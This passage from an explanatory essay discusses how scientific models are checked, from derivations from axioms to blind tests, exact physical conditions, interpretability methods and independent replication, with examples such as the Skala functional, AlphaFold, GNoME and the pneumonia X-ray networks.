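The derivation works just as well with a false axiom. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, A₁ would contain r³ instead of r², and similar multipliers would prove that T² is proportional to r⁴. Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would then take 27 years to orbit instead of 12. The algebra has no mistakes, so only astronomical data can show that the axiom is wrong.

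Axioms that contradict each other are worse, because anything follows from them. If one axiom is x − 1 = 0 and another is x − 2 = 0, subtracting the second from the first gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any formula q then "proves" that q = 0.

AI-Hilbert can use data to choose between conflicting axioms. In one test, the team gave it the correct axioms for how a moving clock slows down, plus a false one that treats light like a thrown ball, whose speed depends on the thrower's. AI-Hilbert used measurements from atomic clocks to identify the false axiom and recover Einstein's formula. This is encouraging, but the team already knew which axiom was false and had included all the true ones. For a new phenomenon, the true axiom may be missing from the list.

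A derivation doesn't make a formula useful. The gradient model of turbulence can be derived from a Taylor series, but simulations that used it became unstable.

Reviewers who demanded a derivation would also reject some of the most important discoveries. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from hot objects that matched the measurements but didn't follow from the physics of the time, which implied that the radiation should increase without limit at higher frequencies. Planck's formula was right, and physicists eventually had to change the axioms.

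## How can an opaque scientific model be checked?

Physicists could read Planck's formula even though it had no derivation. Some of the most useful models in science now have neither a derivation nor a readable form. Besides AlphaFold, the strong rule would exclude Skala, a Microsoft network that estimates part of the energy of a molecule's electrons, and the neural networks that weather services run alongside their physics simulations. A proof checker is little help with these models because predictions such as a protein's shape aren't theorems, so scientists have to test the models in other ways.

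### What the strong rule would cost

The time needed to calculate the energy of a molecule's electrons exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use density functional theory, which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. The theory is exact in principle, but one part of the energy, called the exchange–correlation energy, has no known exact formula. Chemists approximate it with a functional, which takes in the whole density and returns one number. Nearly all functionals in common use are explicit formulas, but the functional Skala is a neural network with 385,217 parameters.

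Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, a paper since updated for Skala 1.1, compared Skala with popular formulas on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems:

| Functional | Type | Weighted average error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| r²SCAN | Formula designed to satisfy exact conditions | 7.25 |
| B97M-V | Formula with 12 fitted constants | 5.56 |
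| ωB97M-V | Formula with 12 fitted constants and a costly extra ingredient | 3.23 |
| Skala 1.1 | Neural network | 2.80 |

Skala's error is 13% smaller than that of ωB97M-V, the best formula in the comparison. ωB97M-V includes an extra ingredient called exact exchange, and formulas with it took roughly three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate. The best formula without it had twice Skala's error. These differences matter because an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold at room temperature. Skala's lead over the best formula may be slightly smaller than 13%, since Luise and colleagues left out COACH, a very recent formula that reportedly improves a little on ωB97M-V.

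Cosmologists train neural networks to approximate the matter power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clumps together at each length scale, because calculating it directly takes so long. In 2024 Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and others used symbolic regression to find a formula for it. The formula's typical error was 0.2%, comparable with the networks' errors, and it ran 36 times faster than one of them. The search had the advantage of starting from an older formula based on physics, which it only had to correct. The problem also has only a few inputs, such as the amounts of ordinary and dark matter, whereas a functional takes a whole field as input.

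### Predictions made before anyone knows the answer

A blind test is the most convincing check on an opaque model, because nobody can fit a model to an answer they haven't seen. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of protein structure this way every two years. Laboratories about to publish a structure give the organisers the protein's sequence, and entrants submit their predictions before the structure becomes public. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

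People could accept that result without trusting DeepMind or understanding the network. But CASP covers only proteins whose structure a laboratory can determine, so it reveals little about floppy proteins with no fixed shape. AlphaFold's predictions also don't replace measurements. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with crystal structures and found a typical difference of 1.0 ångström, while two crystal structures of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 ångström.

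Weather models can be tested blind every day, because each forecast is made before the outcome is known. The European weather centre has run a neural network alongside its physics simulation since February 2025, and anyone can compare both with the weather that follows. These comparisons test forecasts of ordinary weather well, but they include few rare events. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that AI models tend to overfit frequent conditions and miss rare ones. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training a weather network on data without the strongest tropical cyclones. The network underestimated the most intense storms, although its forecasts of ordinary weather were about as good as before.

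Tests on withheld data are weaker than tests on future data, because developers can look at the results and try again. Luise and colleagues removed nearly all of GMTKN55's larger molecules from Skala's training data, and they used separate data to select the final model. However, they also compared versions of Skala on a subset of GMTKN55, so the benchmark wasn't blind in the way that CASP is.

Both a model's predictions and its stated uncertainty need testing. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERaiPHY*, an initiative on statistical standards for AI in physics, that a narrow error band is useful only if somebody can show that it is calibrated. If a weather model is calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days when the model forecasts a 30% chance of rain. But calibration isn't enough by itself. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says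 "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

### 2.2 million crystals

GNoME, another DeepMind network, makes far more predictions than anyone tests in a laboratory. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most likely to be stable. When GNoME was given a full candidate structure, more than 80% of its predictions of stability were counted as correct because they agreed with a density functional calculation. No laboratory had to make the crystals. This showed that GNoME could reproduce the results of a density functional, including its errors, but not that a chemist could make the materials or would want to.

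DeepMind also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is better evidence, but the 736 are only 0.2% of the 380,000 and weren't a random sample.

In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's list contained compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. Thais and colleagues cite GNoME as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Calculated stability is a reasonable clue that a material might exist, but a system that optimises for it can produce many stable crystals that have no practical use.

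Even a laboratory test can be weak if nobody examines the results carefully. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making about 40 new materials from a list of computer predictions. Chemists who re-examined its X-ray data concluded that none of them was new. About two thirds were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged more randomly than the predictions assumed, and the laboratory's software had misidentified them.

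### Answers that theory rules out

Theory can rule out some answers even when nobody knows the right one. Suppose someone compresses a molecule's electron density ρ by a factor γ in every direction while keeping the same number of electrons. The new density is γ³ρ(γr), and the exchange energy, which is the larger part of the exchange–correlation energy, must become exactly γ times as large. The simplest functional is a constant times the integral of ρ^(4/3), and it passes this test:

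∫ [γ³ρ(γr)]^(4/3) dr = γ⁴ · γ⁻³ · ∫ ρ^(4/3) dr = γ · ∫ ρ^(4/3) dr.

An exponent of 5/3 would give γ² and fail.

Physicists have built whole formulas from such conditions. PBE, a popular functional from 1996, multiplies the simplest exchange formula at each point by a factor F, which depends on how steeply the density changes there, written s:

F(s) = 1 + κ − κ/(1 + μs²/κ), where κ = 0.804 and μ ≈ 0.22.

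A reader can trace every part of this expression. When the density is uniform, s is zero and F is 1, which is the exact answer for that case. F stays below 1.804 however large s becomes, which keeps the energy above the Lieb–Oxford bound, a proven limit on how negative it can be. The value of μ comes from how a uniform gas of electrons responds to a small disturbance. A 2015 formula called SCAN satisfies all 17 exact conditions known to apply to functionals of its type, and r²SCAN is a smoother revision that satisfies nearly all of them.

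Skala has a similar outer form:

E = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) · f dr,

where C is a known constant and the arrows mark the two directions of electron spin. In PBE, an explicit formula gives the factor at each point from the density and slope at that point. In Skala, the network computes f, and it also uses information from other points around the same atom. Luise and colleagues built in only a few conditions so that the network would stay flexible:

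| Condition | How Skala meets it |
|---|---|
| The energy scales correctly when the density is very compressed | Built into the formula around the network |
| The energies of two distant molecules add up | Built in |
| The energy stays above the Lieb–Oxford bound | Built in, by keeping f between 0 and 2 |
| Kinetic correlation energy is positive | Learned from data, and met for the atoms tested |

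The last condition holds because electrons move faster when they have to avoid each other. Chemists can test it without opening the network, since the kinetic correlation energy is

T = dE/dγ − E, evaluated at γ = 1.

For helium, E is about −1.067 in atomic units and T should be about 0.037. Compressing helium's density by 1% should therefore make E about 0.97% more negative. If E changed by more than 1%, T would be negative, which is impossible.

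When Luise and colleagues trained Skala only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, it mostly violated this condition. After training on the full set of about 400,000 energy differences, it satisfied the condition for every atom they tested. This is encouraging, because nobody had imposed the condition on the network. But Skala might still violate it for an untested molecule, which could not happen if the condition were built in.

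Satisfying more exact conditions doesn't guarantee better predictions. The conditions rule out many functionals, but infinitely many inaccurate ones still satisfy them. The functional r²SCAN satisfies many more conditions than Luise and colleagues built into Skala, yet its error on the GMTKN55 benchmark is 2.6 times as large as Skala's.

A functional also has to work inside a full calculation, just as a turbulence closure has to work inside a simulation. The chemistry program keeps adjusting the density to lower the energy, so the functional has to handle densities it helped to produce. Luise and colleagues first trained Skala on fixed densities from an older functional. When they began training it on its own densities, many calculations failed to converge, but all of them converged after about 2,000 training steps. To check that Skala wasn't getting the right energies from the wrong densities,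 the team compared its dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule, with accurate reference values. Skala had the smallest typical error of the eight functionals tested.

### One quantity inside known equations

Skala calculates only the exchange–correlation energy, and known formulas supply the rest. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that confining a network to a well-defined physical quantity makes it explainable, however complicated it is inside. People then know what the output means, what units it has and which equation uses it, so they can test it separately.

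A Hamiltonian neural network is a clean example. It learns a single function H, the energy, and Hamilton's equations, the ones behind Schmidt and Lipson's scoring rule, turn H into motion. Under those equations,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

The simulated motion conserves whatever energy function the network learns. But *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out that this verifies only the built-in structure. Suppose the true energy of a weight on a spring is p²/2 + q²/2 and the network learns p²/2 + 2q². The simulated weight will conserve this learned energy perfectly but oscillate twice as fast as the real one. If the real spring also has friction, no energy function the network learns will be right.

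Luise and colleagues make a similar argument for Skala, claiming that at worst it is as accurate as ordinary formulas. Their results with transition metals are a partial exception. On a set of bond energies for pairs of metal atoms, Skala had the largest error of the nine functionals compared, even though its training data included part of the set.

Confining networks worked much better in a study of dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing small charged particles. It is common in space and in planetary rings. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, tracked plastic particles in three dimensions as they floated in a laboratory plasma. They split the forces on each particle into three parts and trained a network for each:

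- the forces from the other particles, one pair at a time;
- the forces from the surroundings, such as gravity and electric fields;
- the drag from the gas.

Together, the networks accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' acceleration. The team also used the model to estimate the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the estimates agreed. An error in one of the learned forces would probably have made them differ.

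The learned forces between particles were not equal and opposite. Physicists attribute this to ions that stream down past each particle and gather below it. This patch of positive charge attracts the particle underneath without an equal pull back on the one above, so Newton's third law holds only when the ions are included. If the team had built the third law into the network, as Lemos and colleagues did for the solar system, they could not have found these forces.

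Standard theory assumes that a particle's charge is proportional to its size, and that the force between particles fades with distance at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. The forces learned from the experiments contradicted both assumptions. The networks were opaque, but physicists could plot the force each one computed against distance and compare it with a theory. The method would still miss anything that doesn't fit its structure. For example, if the interaction among three particles wasn't the sum of their pairwise interactions, the networks would have to fit that effect using the wrong forces.

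### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also try to find out what a network has learned by examining how it works. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying that a network has learned a concept people already have in mind and discovering a concept they haven't thought of. Verification is usually easier. The search for Newton's force inside transformers that predict orbits was verification, but it still ended in a dispute over whether the test had damaged the network.

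One common method, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a network uses two inputs, A and B, to predict a drag of 20 for some flow, and its average prediction is 10. With only A the prediction would be 14, and with only B it would be 12. Adding A first raises the prediction by 4, and adding it after B raises it by 8, so A's share is the average, 6. B's share is the average of 2 and 6, which is 4. The shares add up to 10, the difference between this prediction and the average one.

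SHAP values describe the network, and nature may work differently. SHAP also leaves out an input by replacing it with another value, which can create combinations that never occur in a real flow. Vinuesa and colleagues, who recommend SHAP, warn that explanations can be illusory and need to be tested. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test on methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. They replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers, and some of the methods highlighted nearly the same parts as before.

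A better test of an explanation is to act on it. Vinuesa and colleagues describe researchers who used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to target them. The controller was very effective, which is evidence that the structures mattered in the flow itself and not just in the network.

Examining a network is probably most useful for finding mistakes. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped the networks predict pneumonia in the training data. The networks usually did worse at hospitals they hadn't been trained on. A test on withheld images from the same hospitals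 would have missed the problem.

### Tests by other people

Independent replication is the oldest of these checks. Cornelio and colleagues recall a claim that some bacteria could use arsenic in place of phosphorus. The claim was discredited after other laboratories failed to reproduce it. For an opaque model, replication can mean running the finished model on new problems, retraining it from scratch, or testing its predictions in a laboratory.

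Outside researchers have now tried Skala on problems that it wasn't trained for. Trushin and Kühne (2026), in *Beyond the Ground State*, used it to calculate the energy needed to excite electrons in 12 small molecules. For one treatment of the electron spins, the average errors were:

| | Skala | PBE0, a formula | r²SCAN and PBE, also formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of excitation energy | Smallest | Larger | Larger |
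| Gap between the two kinds | 0.183 eV | 0.085 eV | 0.103 eV for r²SCAN |

Skala's errors in the excitation energies were 0.170 eV when the two unpaired spins were opposed and 0.060 eV when they were parallel. The best formula's errors were 0.411 and 0.255 eV. PBE0 still predicted the gap between the two energies more accurately than Skala because it underestimated both by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled. Anyone who tested only the gap would therefore have preferred PBE0, even though its energies were less accurate.

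*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested Skala on solids, which were absent from its reported training data. For 13 forms of ice, its average error in the energy holding the crystal together was only 1.16 kJ/mol, or about 0.3 kcal/mol. But in a standard set of simple solids, it systematically placed the atoms too close together, an error that tests on ice alone would have missed.

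Microsoft has released Skala and the code for using it, so other researchers can run the model and find out where it fails. Finding out why it fails is much harder, because Microsoft has kept back more than half of the training data, so they can't repeat the training.

### Is reliability enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether passing such tests is enough. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued for computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation they can't follow, as long as it is a reliable process. Most people trust a thermometer on similar grounds, without knowing how it works. As evidence of reliability, Durán and Formanek accept tests of the software against known solutions and experiments, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

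Thais and colleagues, on the other side, want science to provide human understanding, which includes being able to explain why something happens and what would have happened under different conditions. They quote the computer scientist Ellen Zhong, who describes AlphaFold as a "black box that can somehow tell you the folded states" without showing how a protein reaches them. Grosso and colleagues take a similar view of fundamental physics. Somewhere inside it, a network that reproduces the data perfectly may contain the value of the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. Physicists still need that knowledge in the form of a theory, such as a Lagrangian.

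The two sides are partly answering different questions. A reliabilist can agree that AlphaFold doesn't explain folding, and Thais and colleagues can agree that biologists should use its predictions. People can even explore many what-if questions with an opaque model by changing its inputs, but they learn only what would change, not why.

They disagree more seriously about new situations. A process is reliable for a particular kind of task, and somebody has to decide whether a new problem is of that kind. Skala has a good record on the energies of small molecules and a worse one on the spacing of atoms in solids, though it computes the same quantity for both. Nobody could have predicted the trouble with solids from its record on molecules. A chemist who understood why a functional worked might have predicted it, but the gradient model of turbulence showed that understanding isn't a guarantee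 either.

Emily Sullivan, one of Thais's co-authors, takes a position between the two. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to describe, rather than the model's opacity. The pneumonia networks lacked that connection because they had partly learned to recognise hospitals. By this standard, scientists may learn more from an opaque model that has passed many outside tests than from an untested but readable formula.
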